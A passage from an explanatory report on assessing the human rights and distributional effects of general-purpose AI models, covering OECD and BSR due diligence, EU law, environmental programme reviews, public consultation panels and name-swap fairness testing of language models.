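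The OECD also advises the customers. It describes foundation models as possible "control points", places in a supply chain where a few companies deal with many others. Instead of investigating everyone who contributed to its software, the agency could check whether the model company does proper due diligence. This saves work, but the agency may rely on the company's due diligence policy while the company relies on a contract that makes the agency responsible for housing decisions, and neither may compare refusal rates. The agency also can't easily switch providers because, as the OECD acknowledges, only a handful of companies develop general-purpose AI.

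OECD Watch's *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* calls the guidance useful but criticizes it for not identifying AI's many risks to people and the environment. The OECD says it left the range of risks open so the guidance wouldn't go out of date. That is reasonable for a technology with unforeseen uses, but it leaves each company to decide which risks matter. Research ICT Africa's *Human Rights at the drawing board* (2026) reports that, at a B-Tech panel in Geneva, the OECD argued that companies already have the frameworks they need and that the problem is implementing and enforcing them consistently.

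### The few assessments that companies have published

BSR has carried out more than 120 human rights assessments of technology products, company procedures and business operations, including several on generative AI products. Yet it says few assessments of AI had been published in full before its own in 2025. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *B-Tech calls for rights respecting governance of artificial intelligence*, B-Tech cites as company examples Google's assessment of its Celebrity Recognition tool and an assessment Microsoft commissioned of its cloud and AI technologies for businesses.

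Google's tool only recognises famous people in pictures and videos. Google offers it only to approved customers, mainly media and entertainment companies, and lets celebrities ask to be left out. Google can set these limits because it knows what the tool is for and whose faces are in it. Microsoft's assessment is closer to assessing a general-purpose model, because its business customers decide for themselves how to use cloud computing and AI.

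BSR's own assessment covers everyone from the suppliers of training data to individual users. BSR interviewed people from each part of the industry, researchers and civil-society organisations, and drew on its earlier confidential work. Staff of OpenAI and Google also gave input. BSR doesn't describe interviews with people harmed by a particular product, such as rejected tenants. Generative AI affects so many people that any small selection of them would have been rather arbitrary, but the assessment mostly reflects what professionals expect to go wrong.

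BSR's main finding about model developers is that they may be unable to address every risk in the model itself, and perhaps shouldn't try. Content that is harmful in one setting may be acceptable in another, so too many general restrictions make a model worse for legitimate uses. Deployers see the risks more clearly but often can't reduce them. BSR also recommends a single point of contact when several companies have to provide a remedy together. A rejected tenant could then complain to one office, instead of being passed from the agency to the software firm to the model company.

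It is hard to say what BSR's assessment changed. BSR addressed its recommendations to a whole industry and published practical guides with them, so no single company had to accept them or explain a refusal. Assessing one provider and following up a year later would give much better evidence of whether the method works.

### Objections and replies

Secrecy is the most obvious weakness. An outsider can't check the ratings in a confidential report, or even learn that a consultant recommended against a release. Companies can argue that staff speak more frankly in private, and that a detailed account of a model's weaknesses could help people abuse it. But they can remove the dangerous details and still publish which groups they considered, whom they consulted and what they decided to change. Companies already have to publish roughly that much to follow the Guiding Principles, and Canadian departments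 publish their completed questionnaires.

Companies also choose their own priorities. A provider could put cyberattacks first and discrimination second and leave out housing, just as it could choose a convenient range in the calculation for tutoring and tenant screening. The OECD expects companies to publish their criteria and show progress against dated targets. Governments that follow its guidelines run National Contact Points, offices that can consider complaints about companies. These checks are useful, but a tenant can complain about a model's maker only if she knows that a model was involved.

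Starting with the most severe harms can leave small, widespread losses unaddressed. Suppose a chatbot gives slightly poor advice about deposits, and 500,000 tenants lose £20 each, while a screening tool wrongly refuses 200 people, who lose £5,000 each. The first group's losses total £10 million and the second's £1 million. A provider that looks mainly at gravity will start with the 200, and most people would probably agree with that order. The Principles also cover the smaller losses, since scope is part of severity and a company should move on to lesser harms once it has dealt with the worst. But an assessor may not consider a £20 loss a human rights matter at all, and so leave it out of the assessment.

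Human rights due diligence also gives little weight to benefits. BSR describes opportunities as well as risks, but under the Guiding Principles a company can't use a good effect on some people to excuse a failure to respect the rights of others. This guards against using the benefits of tutoring to justify discrimination in housing. But a company can complete every step without finding out who gains from its model, including whether poorer pupils use it as a tutor as much as richer ones.

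Benefits can still influence the choice of remedy. The OECD suggests weighing them when a company decides how to reduce a risk, and BSR asks whether a less restrictive measure would achieve the same goal. If a provider blocked every question about renting, rental agents couldn't use the model to score applicants, but tenants would also lose help with eviction notices. Blocking only scoring would protect applicants while restricting other users less.

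### What EU law requires after the 2025–2026 amendment

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive of 2024 made part of this voluntary system compulsory for very large companies. The EU postponed the directive in April 2025 and narrowed it in February 2026. It now covers EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and a worldwide turnover above €1.5 billion, and foreign companies with a turnover above €1.5 billion inside the EU. Covered companies must comply from July 2029, and the biggest model providers may well be among them. The 2026 amendment also dropped the EU-wide rules on civil liability, so whether victims can sue depends mainly on national law.

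The directive's downstream rules are much narrower than those in the Guiding Principles. They cover only business partners that distribute, transport or store a company's product for it or on its behalf, so they don't cover a letting agency that uses a model to screen tenants. A cloud company that resells the model for its provider might count as a distributor. But the directive's preamble excludes a company's downstream partners when it is selling a service, and access to a model over the internet looks more like a service than a product.

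The duty covers a company's suppliers more fully than its customers. A landlord or bank big enough to fall under the directive has to examine the suppliers that help it provide its services, which may include the company behind its AI model. The model company doesn't have to examine how the landlord or bank uses the model.

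## Assessing before uses are known: programme reviews, scenarios and consultation

An AI company that follows the UN's Guiding Principles has to look for harm before it knows most of its customers. Environmental planners have dealt with a similar problem for decades. For example, a government that opens a desert to solar power has to consider the effects before any firm proposes a plant.

### A broad review first, then narrower ones

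The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1970 requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions, including many permits for private firms, before finalising them. If an agency foresees significant effects, it writes an environmental impact statement, which also compares alternatives. If it expects no significant effects, or can't tell, it generally writes a shorter environmental assessment. Finishing a review doesn't grant or refuse a permit, because other laws generally govern that decision (Congressional Research Service, 2026, *H.R. 4776, Standardizing Permitting and Expediting Economic Development Act (SPEED Act)*).

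An agency can also review a whole programme before any project exists. In 2012 the Interior Department finished such a review for solar power on public land in six western states. The department picked 17 zones for large solar plants and ruled out much other land, without knowing which firms would apply. When a firm later proposes a plant inside a zone, officials can write a narrower review that relies on the earlier one for regional questions and covers only the site in detail, a practice planners call tiering.

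Under the U.S. Code as of March 2026, an agency may rely on a programme review for five years without re-examining it, unless substantial new circumstances or information about harmful effects come to light. After that, the agency must re-evaluate the analysis and its underlying assumptions before relying on it again. This rule may already be out of date. President Trump signed a permitting law on 3 December, according to the White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026). A draft of that law, the U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), has a section on programme reviews.

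The campaign group Earthjustice argued in its *Guide to the Impacts of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) that the bill as introduced would "freeze federal analysis in time" and stop agencies from responding to new science. Developers reasonably want certainty before they spend money on a power line. But for a general-purpose model, an assessment that couldn't be updated would be close to useless, because most of what an assessor needs to know becomes known after release.

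Tiering seems to save time. The Clean Air Task Force's *NEPA by the Numbers* (2026) reports that agencies rarely used programme or tiered reviews for low-carbon energy, but that tiered impact statements were faster than standard ones. This comparison somewhat overstates the time saved, because it leaves out the time spent writing the programme review first. The same analysis found that agencies had excluded 91 percent of energy-related actions from detailed review because such actions don't normally do significant harm.

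The EU has a similar procedure, strategic environmental assessment, under a directive from 2001. It covers public plans, in areas such as energy, transport and land use, that set the terms for approving later projects. Before adopting a plan, the authority reports on its likely effects and on reasonable alternatives, and consults the public. Afterwards it must publish an account of how it used the responses, and monitor the plan's effects so that it can spot unforeseen harm early and respond.

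### How far downstream an assessor must look

Every broad review has to limit which effects it covers, and in 2025 the US Supreme Court allowed agencies to set narrower limits. The Surface Transportation Board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the dispute was over the extra oil drilling in the basin and extra refining on the Gulf Coast that the railway might encourage. An appeals court had thrown out the approval in 2023, partly because it found that the Board hadn't properly assessed these effects.

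The Supreme Court reversed that decision by 8 votes to 0 on 29 May 2025. According to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, the Court held that the appeals court should have deferred to the Board, and that NEPA didn't require the Board to consider upstream and downstream projects separate in time or place from the railway. *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* (Kranz and Perls, 2025) adds that an agency needn't analyse the effects of projects outside its control. Agencies can still choose a broader review. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court acknowledged a "gray area" and told judges to leave the scope of a review to the agency.

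The new permitting law may have removed some of that choice. *What NEPA reform could mean for habitat review* (Waters, 2026) reports that the bill as introduced required agencies to consider only effects with a reasonably close causal relationship to the immediate project.

NEPA doesn't apply to a private company that releases a model, but such a company may be tempted to use the Court's reasoning. A letting agency's use of the model to screen tenants is a separate project by a separate firm, like the refinery on the Gulf Coast. If the provider could ignore the screening for that reason, it could ignore nearly all of its model's effects on people who aren't its customers.

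However, the Board had no authority over drilling or refining, so it couldn't have prevented any harms it found by studying them. A provider that runs its model on its own computers can cut off a customer, so it has much less excuse for not studying the harms its customers might cause. A provider that has published its model for download is closer to the Board's position, although it could have chosen not to publish.

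### What carries over to a model

Like the Interior Department, the provider makes a single general decision, and other organisations then make many specific ones. Some effects are visible only to whoever makes the general decision. A letting agency that assesses its own screening tool may not know that its competitors use the same model and are likely to make the same mistakes, but the provider can find out.

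Environmental agencies also sort actions by risk, much as the OECD suggests providers do with their sales. A customer with a risky use could complete its own assessment before starting, and the provider's general findings about errors and biases would save it some of the work.

But the Interior Department could study dust, water and wildlife without naming any firm because it knew that every project would be a solar plant. The provider of a general-purpose model doesn't know whether its next customer will be a school or a landlord, so its broad review has to cover effects that have almost nothing in common.

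The second review is also much less certain to happen for an AI model. A solar firm needs permission to build on public land, and its application prompts officials to start the narrower review. A letting agency can start scoring prospective tenants with a chatbot without asking anyone for permission, so the broad review is the only one those tenants will get unless a law like the EU's AI Act or a term in the provider's contract creates a second checkpoint. Under tiering, officials can leave details out of the first review because a later one will cover them, but if a provider does the same, those details may never be assessed.

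Another difficulty is that AI products can spread quickly. A solar plant takes years to plan and build, whereas ChatGPT had a million users within five days of its release in November 2022. The Council on Environmental Quality (2014), the White House office that oversees NEPA, issued guidance, since withdrawn, on how agencies should handle new proposals that arrive while they are still preparing a programme review. For a model with early customers, new proposals would normally arrive during the review.

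The American rule lets agencies rely on an assessment for five years, which is far too long for a product that changes every few months. Its provision for reopening the analysis early under new circumstances is more useful. Before release, a provider could decide what would count as new circumstances, such as a new version of the model, a contract with a large property-software firm, or tenant screening growing past 10 percent of activity.

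### Asking people to imagine the uses

A broad review of a model still needs a list of uses, and somebody has to imagine most of them before release. Designers have developed many exercises for this. *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* (Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan, 2025) describes several, including Envisioning Cards, which prompt a group to discuss a technology's long-term effects on different people, and Timelines, in which developers turn news headlines into fictional stories.

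Scenario writing takes more effort from each participant. Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2024), in *Anticipating Impacts*, surveyed 119 news consumers, technology developers and content creators. Each wrote a scenario about how generative AI might do harm in the news environment and what could reduce the harm. The researchers sorted the scenarios by theme and found that the harms participants expected differed between the three groups. Stories are useful for distributional assessment because the writer has to specify who is harmed and how. Someone writing about a rejected tenant has to decide who she is, why the software marked her down and what happened next, details that a phrase like "bias in screening" can leave out. A vivid story isn't evidence that the harm is common.

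Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) let the public choose the uses in *Particip-AI*, a survey of 295 people from varied backgrounds. Participants proposed uses for AI, described the harms and benefits of developing them, considered what would happen if nobody did, and said whether they should be developed. They mostly proposed uses in personal life and society, while industry concentrates on business. They also named harms that complemented those on experts' lists, such as a loss of trust in AI and in institutions. An assessor who asked only about error rates would have missed this harm, because people can lose trust in a housing office even if its software is accurate.

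Participants' answers about how bad it would be not to develop a use helped to predict whether they wanted it developed. Most of the impact assessments described so far barely cover what people would lose without the software, so they can't record this part of the participants' judgement.

Specialists inside companies know more about what a model can do, but they face other obstacles to assessing its effects. Deng and colleagues interviewed 25 industry computing researchers and found that their attention to social effects was affected by their relationship with product teams, a company culture that favoured speed, misconceptions about social impact and a lack of support. Those researchers and 16 specialists then helped design an assessment template, which 15 interns at a large US technology company tried for a week. The trial revealed both strengths and limitations in the template, but it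 didn't involve people whom the interns' research might eventually harm, and a week is too short for any of the imagined harms to happen.

### Letting a language model write the list

Software can now do much of this listing. Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023) built one such tool, *AHA!*, which starts from a description of where somebody plans to use AI. It pairs each kind of bad behaviour by the system with each kind of person who might be involved, and writes the start of a short story for each pair. Crowd workers or a language model then complete the story by describing a harm. For tenant screening, one story might begin with a screening system that gives inconsistent scores and an applicant who has already given notice on her old flat. Six kinds of behaviour and ten kinds of people would produce 60 stories, including many that a tired committee would miss.

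The researchers collected 4,113 harms for five uses. The crowd and the model together produced a more varied set than either did alone, which is a good reason to keep people involved. But the method starts from a specified use, so it can't identify harms to tenants, for example, until someone has thought of tenant screening.

Farsight, a tool Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues presented in 2024, deals with part of this problem. It takes the prompt a developer is writing for a language model, shows news stories about related incidents, and generates possible uses, affected people and harms for the developer to edit. In a study of 42 people building AI prototypes, participants were better at identifying harms on their own after using it. But Farsight is designed for people building applications, so it suits the software firm that makes a screening product better than the company that trained the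 model.

Today's models would probably write longer and better lists than those of 2023 and 2024. A long list isn't necessarily a complete one, though, and a language model may keep returning to harms that people have already written about at length. An assessor can get a rough idea of what is missing with a method that biologists use to count animals. Suppose two groups work separately, one lists 40 uses, the other lists 30, and 12 appear on both lists. If every use were equally easy to think of, then:

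estimated total = (40 × 30) ÷ 12 = 100

Together the groups found 58 different uses, so about 42 would be missing. The true number missing is probably higher, because obvious uses like tutoring turn up on both lists and inflate the overlap. Two language models trained on similar text would miss even more of the same uses. The estimate also covers only uses that somebody could have thought of at the time.

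### Comparing forecasts with what happened

None of these studies checked whether the imagined harms later occurred. Buckley (1991) did this for ordinary projects, comparing testable predictions in Australian environmental impact statements with later monitoring data, and found an average accuracy of 44 percent. The predictions were less accurate where the damage was worse than expected. Predicting the effects of an identified project at a known site ought to be easier than predicting the uses of a model.

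For general-purpose models, the best evidence comes from *Lessons Learned on Language Model Safety and Misuse*, OpenAI's 2022 account of GPT-3. Before release, the company had paid particular attention to political disinformation. It later found people misusing the model for a much wider range of purposes, some of which it hadn't anticipated and others it hadn't expected to be so common. Its examples included spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. This is one company's description of deliberate misuse, not a controlled comparison, and it doesn't show how well OpenAI predicted ordinary uses or who gained from them.

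Even so, it suggests that assessors misjudge how common uses will be as well as which uses are possible. Medical spam was already a known idea in 2020. Assessors could have listed it and still assigned most of the safety staff to election propaganda if they hadn't estimated how common each use would be. Before release, assessors can set bounds on each use's share of total use, then later replace those bounds with figures from records of actual use.

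A provider could make its forecasts easier to check by publishing a dated list of expected uses, affected groups and harms when it releases a model, then comparing the list with actual outcomes a year later. The omissions might embarrass the company, but the comparison would give it the record of past errors that HM Treasury wants analysts to use when they correct for optimism. It would also show the next panel what the last one had missed.

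### Who can speak for people nobody has identified

A city that plans to score welfare applicants can consult people who receive welfare, but a model provider that hasn't thought of welfare scoring doesn't know to invite them. The provider can instead consult a random sample of the public, organisations that represent vulnerable groups, or people affected by similar tools in the past, though all three are imperfect substitutes.

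Random selection prevents a company from picking people who favour it, but it can easily miss small groups. If one adult in 200 has recently fled a violent partner and a provider picks 40 adults at random, the chance that the panel includes nobody in that situation is 0.995 to the power of 40, or about 82 percent. Even a sample of 1,000 would contain only about five such people, and they might have good reason not to disclose their situation.

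In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot's behaviour. The sample was chosen to reflect the population by age, gender, income and region. After a pilot produced many off-topic suggestions, the organisers screened out people who weren't familiar with generative AI. This made the answers more useful, but it also excluded people who may be affected by chatbots without having used one, such as a benefit claimant whose caseworker may soon use a chatbot to process their file.

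The exercise produced a principle that the company's own list lacked. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added a principle on respect for disability rights from this research. But the public influenced the finished product only through what Anthropic chose to adopt, and participants had no say over whether to release a model.

Representative organisations can fill some of the gaps. A women's refuge can explain why someone may leave out her address for safety, without asking any resident to identify herself. But its staff may know little about migrants' problems with credit records, and a tenants' union may speak mainly for people who already have a tenancy. The provider also chooses which organisations to consult, so it can prefer those that are polite, well known or dependent on its donations. It could reduce that problem by letting an outside body choose most of the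 panel's members, paying them, and publishing which groups have no one on the panel.

Consultations also need to include people who stand to gain from a model. A panel of tenants' advocates might sensibly demand strict limits on a model without anyone mentioning the pupils who would lose it as a tutor.

### A standing panel or a consultation for each deployment

A provider can keep one panel for all its models or require its customers to consult people about each important use. The table compares these options for tenant screening.

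| | Standing panel at the provider | Consultation by the letting agency |
|---|---|---|
| When it meets | Before and after each release | Before the agency starts scoring applicants |
| What members know | The model's tests, and patterns across many customers | The questions, the flats, and how staff use the score |
| Who takes part | People with varied experience, few of them current applicants | Current and rejected applicants, and local advisers |
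| What it can change | Release dates, banned uses, contract terms | Whether to use a score, and how applicants can appeal |
| What it may miss | Local practices and uses nobody has proposed | The same model operating at every other agency |

The standing panel can learn from its mistakes, because the same people see one release after another. But its members may grow close to the company, or learn so much that they no longer react as ordinary applicants would. The agency's consultation avoids both problems, but thousands of customers can't each hold a serious one. The same few housing charities would receive invitations every week, and most would stop answering.

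Züger, State and Winter (2026), in *Impact Matters!*, give a reason to keep the local consultation anyway. They argue that AI's worldwide environmental benefit or burden can hardly be calculated, and that assessors have to examine costs and benefits case by case. They also want affected people to be able to influence a project's design and governance. Their method uses interviews to audit a specific project after deployment, so a provider couldn't use it to decide whether to release a model.

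It is probably sensible for a standing panel to decide which uses need local consultation, and for the customer to consult only on those. The customer would then send the provider a summary. If four agencies in different cities reported that applicants couldn't explain gaps in their address histories, the panel would have good grounds to ask for a change in the model or the contract.

### When consultation becomes a formality

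Critics of consultation say that organisations listen and then do what they had already planned. Amsterdam's experience gives this criticism some support. Guo, Geiger and Braun (2025) report in *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment to Create Fair Welfare AI* that the city's standing Participation Council, made up of benefit recipients, advocates and others, objected to Smart Check, but the city went on to its live pilot anyway. The council knew exactly which tool it was discussing and whom it would affect, but it had only an advisory role and couldn't stop the pilot.

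Something similar can happen to written assessments. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, began requiring authors to discuss the broader impact of their work. Deng and colleagues cite an examination of the resulting statements that found their quality "spotty at best". The next year the organisers relaxed the requirement and put a question about negative effects into a longer checklist. Authors who must write a paragraph to submit a paper have a strong reason to write it, but much less reason to change their research.

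If a panel first sees a model a week before launch, only small changes are realistic. The EU's environmental procedure requires consultation while the authority can still choose between alternatives, and the authority must later explain its choice. A provider could do the same by showing the panel at least three options before it decides, such as general release, release with screening banned, and a limited trial with schools, and then publishing its answer to each serious objection.

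Members also need a way to test what the company tells them. With a small budget and access to the model, they could hire someone to submit the same rental application under different names. Otherwise, a tenants' advocate who suspects a problem would have to argue from experience against a company that has many test results.

The hardest question is whether a panel should be able to stop a release. A power to delay is easier to defend than a veto. A veto would end the complaint that nobody has to listen to the panel, but nobody elected the panel, and it might block a useful model because of a harm that is easy to imagine but very rare. With a power to delay, a two-thirds majority could, for example, hold back one use for 60 days while an outside tester investigated it. The company's board would then have to decide publicly whether to allow that use. If the panel held back use by landlords,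 schools could still use the model as a tutor in the meantime.

Companies will object that a rival may use those 60 days to win their customers, and the objection has some merit when only one company has such a rule. A regulator could apply the rule to every large provider. Without such regulation, a panel has power only as long as the company tolerates it, so members should at least have the right to publish their advice and their reasons if they resign.

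## Testing a model for differences between groups

Before releasing a model, a provider can give it the same rental application under two names that suggest different groups, compare the results, and repeat the test thousands of times. The provider can do this before it has any customers, as long as it guesses that someone will use the model to judge people. Whether the results predict what happens to real applicants depends largely on how closely the test resembles the eventual use.

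### From a prompt to a score

Some tests check for stereotypes. WinoBias is a set of 3,160 sentences about people's jobs, including "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients." In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) asked models whom "he" refers to. They took the probabilities of "physician" and "secretary" as the next word, rescaled them to add up to 1, and recorded the figure for the correct answer, the physician. They then repeated this with "she" in place of "he". If the correct answer gets 0.9 with "he" and 0.6 with "she", the difference is 0.3. The average difference over all the sentences is the model's stereotype score. A score of zero means that, on average, the model does equally well whether or not a sentence fits the stereotype.

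Other stereotype tests count choices. In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) asked models to fill a gap in a sentence about a person "considered pure and sacred" by choosing one of four Indian communities. They counted "Brahmin", a high-ranking caste, as the stereotypical answer. A model's score is the share of its answers that are stereotypical. Refusals don't count as answers, so readers also need the refusal rate. A model that refuses 90 of 100 prompts and gives stereotypical answers to eight of the other ten scores 0.8.

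The same model can get very different scores when the test format changes. GPT-5.4-mini scored 1.00 when it had to choose which group should get authority or resources, and 0.57 when it completed sentences about the same groups. It refused 23 percent of the choices and 2 percent of the sentences. Kumar and colleagues conclude that safety training suppresses stereotypes in obvious tests and leaves them intact elsewhere. But among the prompts this model answered, it scored higher on the more obvious test, so the figures are stronger evidence that format affects scores than that safety training explains the difference.

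Name-swap tests look at decisions. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, took about 6,000 real US advertisements for entry-level jobs and wrote four pairs of candidate profiles for each. The two profiles in a pair were identical except for the name, which was distinctively Black in one and distinctively White in the other. The prompt told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. With GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, only the White-sounding name got a "yes" in 953 pairs, and only the Black-sounding name in 443. In all the other pairs the two names got the same answer. The gap is therefore:

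(953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

For every 1,000 applicants with each kind of name, that is about 21 extra interviews for those with White-sounding names.

A dialect test works the same way. A tester writes a tenant's complaint about a broken boiler in both standard American English and African American English, and asks the model to rate the urgency of each version out of ten. The tester then averages the gap between the two ratings over many complaints. Swaps like these change only one signal, so the tester knows what caused the difference. But real applicants with different names usually differ in other ways too, such as the length of their address histories, and a name-swap test leaves those differences out.

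A provider can compare a model's accuracy between groups on questions that have a right answer. For example, it could ask in English and in Somali how much of a £900 deposit a tenant gets back after a £150 deduction. If the model gets 940 of 1,000 such questions right in English and 860 in Somali, the gap is 8 percentage points. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* cites research showing similar gaps in speech systems, which consistently do worse for speakers of African American English. It points out that a courtroom relying on the transcripts would put those errors into the official record. Accuracy gaps are easier to interpret than stereotype scores, because a wrong answer about a deposit can cost the tenant money directly.

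### Why no test can certify a model as fair for every use

*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) argues that no general-purpose language model can be fair in the strict senses that researchers developed for software that does one job.

One problem is that nobody can remove group membership from text. A lender with a conventional scoring program can delete the column for gender, although postcodes may still reveal race and income. A language model learns from ordinary writing, which is full of such information. The paper's example is a sentence about Alice, who had an easy time on a trip to South America because she grew up in Portugal. Without the mention of Portugal, the sentence no longer makes sense. Removing the information would also damage other uses of the model, because a doctor has to consider whether a patient is pregnant even though a lender shouldn't.

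Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, provide some evidence for this premise. They biased models' interview decisions by adding membership of a college alumni network to CVs without names. The college was either historically Black, such as Howard, or mainly White, such as Georgetown. The bias shrank considerably when they neutralised the models' internal representation of race, so race was probably a large part of the cause, though the researchers acknowledge that a college also signals prestige and region.

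The next premise is that a measure of fairness depends on the population and the use. Suppose that, in every group, a CV screen passes 80 percent of qualified applicants (its true-positive rate) and 20 percent of unqualified ones (its false-positive rate). Its precision is the share of passed applicants who are qualified.

| Per 100 applicants | Half are qualified | A fifth are qualified |
|---|---|---|
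| Qualified applicants who pass | 40 of 50 | 16 of 20 |
| Unqualified applicants who pass | 10 of 50 | 16 of 80 |
| Precision | 40 ÷ 50 = 80% | 16 ÷ 32 = 50% |

At one employer, half of group A's applicants and half of group B's are qualified, so precision is 80 percent for each group. At another employer using the same model, half of A's applicants are qualified but only a fifth of B's are, perhaps because the job was advertised differently. Precision there is 80 percent for A and 50 percent for B.

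The provider could try to fix this by adjusting the screen so that only 5 percent of unqualified members of B pass. At the second employer, 16 qualified and 4 unqualified members of B would then pass, which restores precision to 80 percent. But at the first employer, B's precision would rise to 94 percent while A's stayed at 80. The provider can't equalise precision at both employers unless the model has information about which one is using it.

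A qualified applicant has an 80 percent chance of passing in either group and at either employer, so the original screen is fair by that measure. The employer may care more about precision, since it pays for interviews with unqualified applicants. Amsterdam's officials could choose between measures because they knew what a flag led to, but a model provider doesn't know what its model's outputs will lead to. The error rates are also unlikely to stay the same across occupations, since a model that assesses accountants' CVs accurately may make more mistakes with nurses' CVs. Anthis and colleagues cite a proof by Lechner and others that no nontrivial model can perform fairly across every population it might serve.

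Tools that each select two groups at the same rate can still favour one group when used together. Suppose an employer uses one tool to score CVs and another to score recorded answers, and meets only the applicants who pass both. Each tool passes 50 of every 100 applicants in each group. In group A, both tools pass the same 50 people. In group B, passing one tool is unrelated to passing the other, so only about 25 pass both, half as many as in group A.

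The other part of the system may be a person. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which 528 people screened CVs with help from a simulated AI that preferred some races. Even when the AI was moderately biased, participants followed its recommendations up to 90 percent of the time. Providers therefore may not be able to rely on human reviewers to correct a model's bias.

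Anthis and colleagues also consider the people who supply the content. A search engine can share visitors fairly among websites about roasting coffee, but a chatbot that answers questions about roasting itself may send visitors to none of them. Tests that swap users' names would not detect this loss, so a distributional assessment has to look for it separately.

### What the argument leaves open

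Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that their argument isn't a mathematical proof, despite the word "impossibility" in the paper's title, and that somebody may invent a definition of fairness that suits general-purpose models better. They also leave open how far a model can partly satisfy the existing measures.

If the CV screen improved to a 95 percent true-positive rate and a 5 percent false-positive rate, its precision would be 95 percent where half the applicants are qualified and 83 percent where a fifth are. The improvement would shrink the gap from 30 points to 12 but would not close it.

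The argument shows that a provider can't honestly certify a model as fair in general from a few test results, but it doesn't follow that all models are equally unfair or that testing is pointless. A model that rejected every applicant with a Somali name would be unfair in any hiring process, and the provider could discover this without knowing which employers would use the model.

### Whether test scores predict decisions

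Older language software represented words as lists of numbers called word embeddings. Researchers tested these for bias by measuring whether "he" was closer to "programmer" than "she" was, and many assumed that a larger difference meant more discrimination in products. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues checked this assumption across hundreds of trained models in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) and found no reliable relationship between bias in the embeddings and bias in the software that used them.

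Lum and colleagues found much the same with seven chat models from the Llama 2 and Flan-PaLM families. They compared three short tests, including WinoBias, with three writing tasks: bedtime stories, profiles of imaginary users, and exercises for people learning English. Among the three Llama 2 models, the middle-sized one looked least biased on all three short tests. But it was the least biased in only two of the nine combinations of writing task and measure, so picking a model at random would have worked about as well as using the short tests. Results also differed between the writing tasks, so a provider that tested bedtime stories would have learned little about language exercises.

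A test can mislead even when it uses the right task. In *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2024) had ten open models score CVs, then simulated employers who picked the highest scorers. The difference between groups' average scores had a correlation of only 0.13 with the difference in who was selected. This can happen if, for example, four applicants from group A score 8, 8, 8 and 0, and four from group B score 6 each. Both groups average 6, but an employer with three places would pick only applicants from group A.

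A measure based on ranking does better because it compares applicants in pairs. In the example, the A applicant scores higher than the B applicant in 12 of the 16 pairs and lower in 4, so the measure is 12/16 − 4/16 = 0.5 in A's favour. In the study, this measure had a correlation of 0.86 with actual selection gaps. When the models graded essays, the simple average worked nearly as well as ranking (0.89 against 0.94), probably because the scores were less lopsided. The study's models were small and are now old, but the arithmetic applies to any model that ranks people for a limited number of places.

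In *Bias after Prompting* (2025), Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, most of them at Apple, found a stronger relationship between a model's bias before and after adaptation. They argue that earlier studies found weak relationships partly because those studies used different measures before and after adapting a model. They instead measured how much more often a model picked an occupation when the sentence contained "he" rather than "she", both before and after adding task instructions. Across 40 occupations, the two sets of results had a correlation of at least 0.94 in all four open models. For other characteristics, the minimum correlation ranged from 0.42 for nationality to 0.99 for socioeconomic status.

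However, a high correlation doesn't mean that the bias stays the same size. In the largest Llama model tested, the average gap fell from 22 to 10 percent after prompting, although the same occupations were still biased in the same direction. The "application" was also WinoBias, in multiple-choice form. The experiment therefore shows that a bias can persist when the instructions change, but not that a WinoBias score predicts whom an employer will hire.

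*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested that kind of inference on eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. In one part, each model had to say what social status a Chilean surname suggested by dividing 100 points among the possible answers. In the other, it scored invented applications, identical apart from the name, for jobs, university places, research fellowships and legal aid.

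Gemini rated elite surnames 62 points higher for high status than common ones, but its scores for the matched applications differed by a hundredth of a point. In five of the eight models, the effect on decisions was demonstrably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. The correlation between association and decision across the models was 0.20, but eight models are too few to estimate it precisely. By a rough calculation, the data fit a true correlation anywhere from −0.6 to 0.8. Most of the applications also came with explicit scoring rules, which leave less room for prejudice than a vague request to find "a good fit". Abdullah X had planned to repeat the runs and try the test in English, but skipped both because spending had reached $7.10, above a preset limit of $6.75.

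These results conflict less than they appear to, because the studies used different tasks. Sivakumar and colleagues changed the instructions but kept the task, and the bias persisted. Abdullah X also changed the task, from guessing a family's status to scoring an application, and the bias mostly disappeared. A provider that wants to know whether its model is biased in hiring should therefore test it on hiring tasks.

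### Hiring tests on newer models

Even a hiring test's results can go out of date quickly. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White-sounding names, but none of the 13 later models they tested did. Nine favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points, and the other four showed no clear difference. Most of the newer models also favoured women, one by 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no clear gap by race or gender. An assessor relying on the 2023 result would have warned the wrong group about several of the later models.

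The study also compares the models with human employers, which most model tests do not do. An earlier field experiment sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies and found a gap of 1.6 points in favour of White-sounding names. GPT-3.5-turbo did somewhat worse than the employers by this measure, and GPT-5.4-mini did better. The comparison is approximate, because the models could answer "yes" to any number of applicants, and the researchers switched off the step-by-step reasoning that an employer using the model might leave on.

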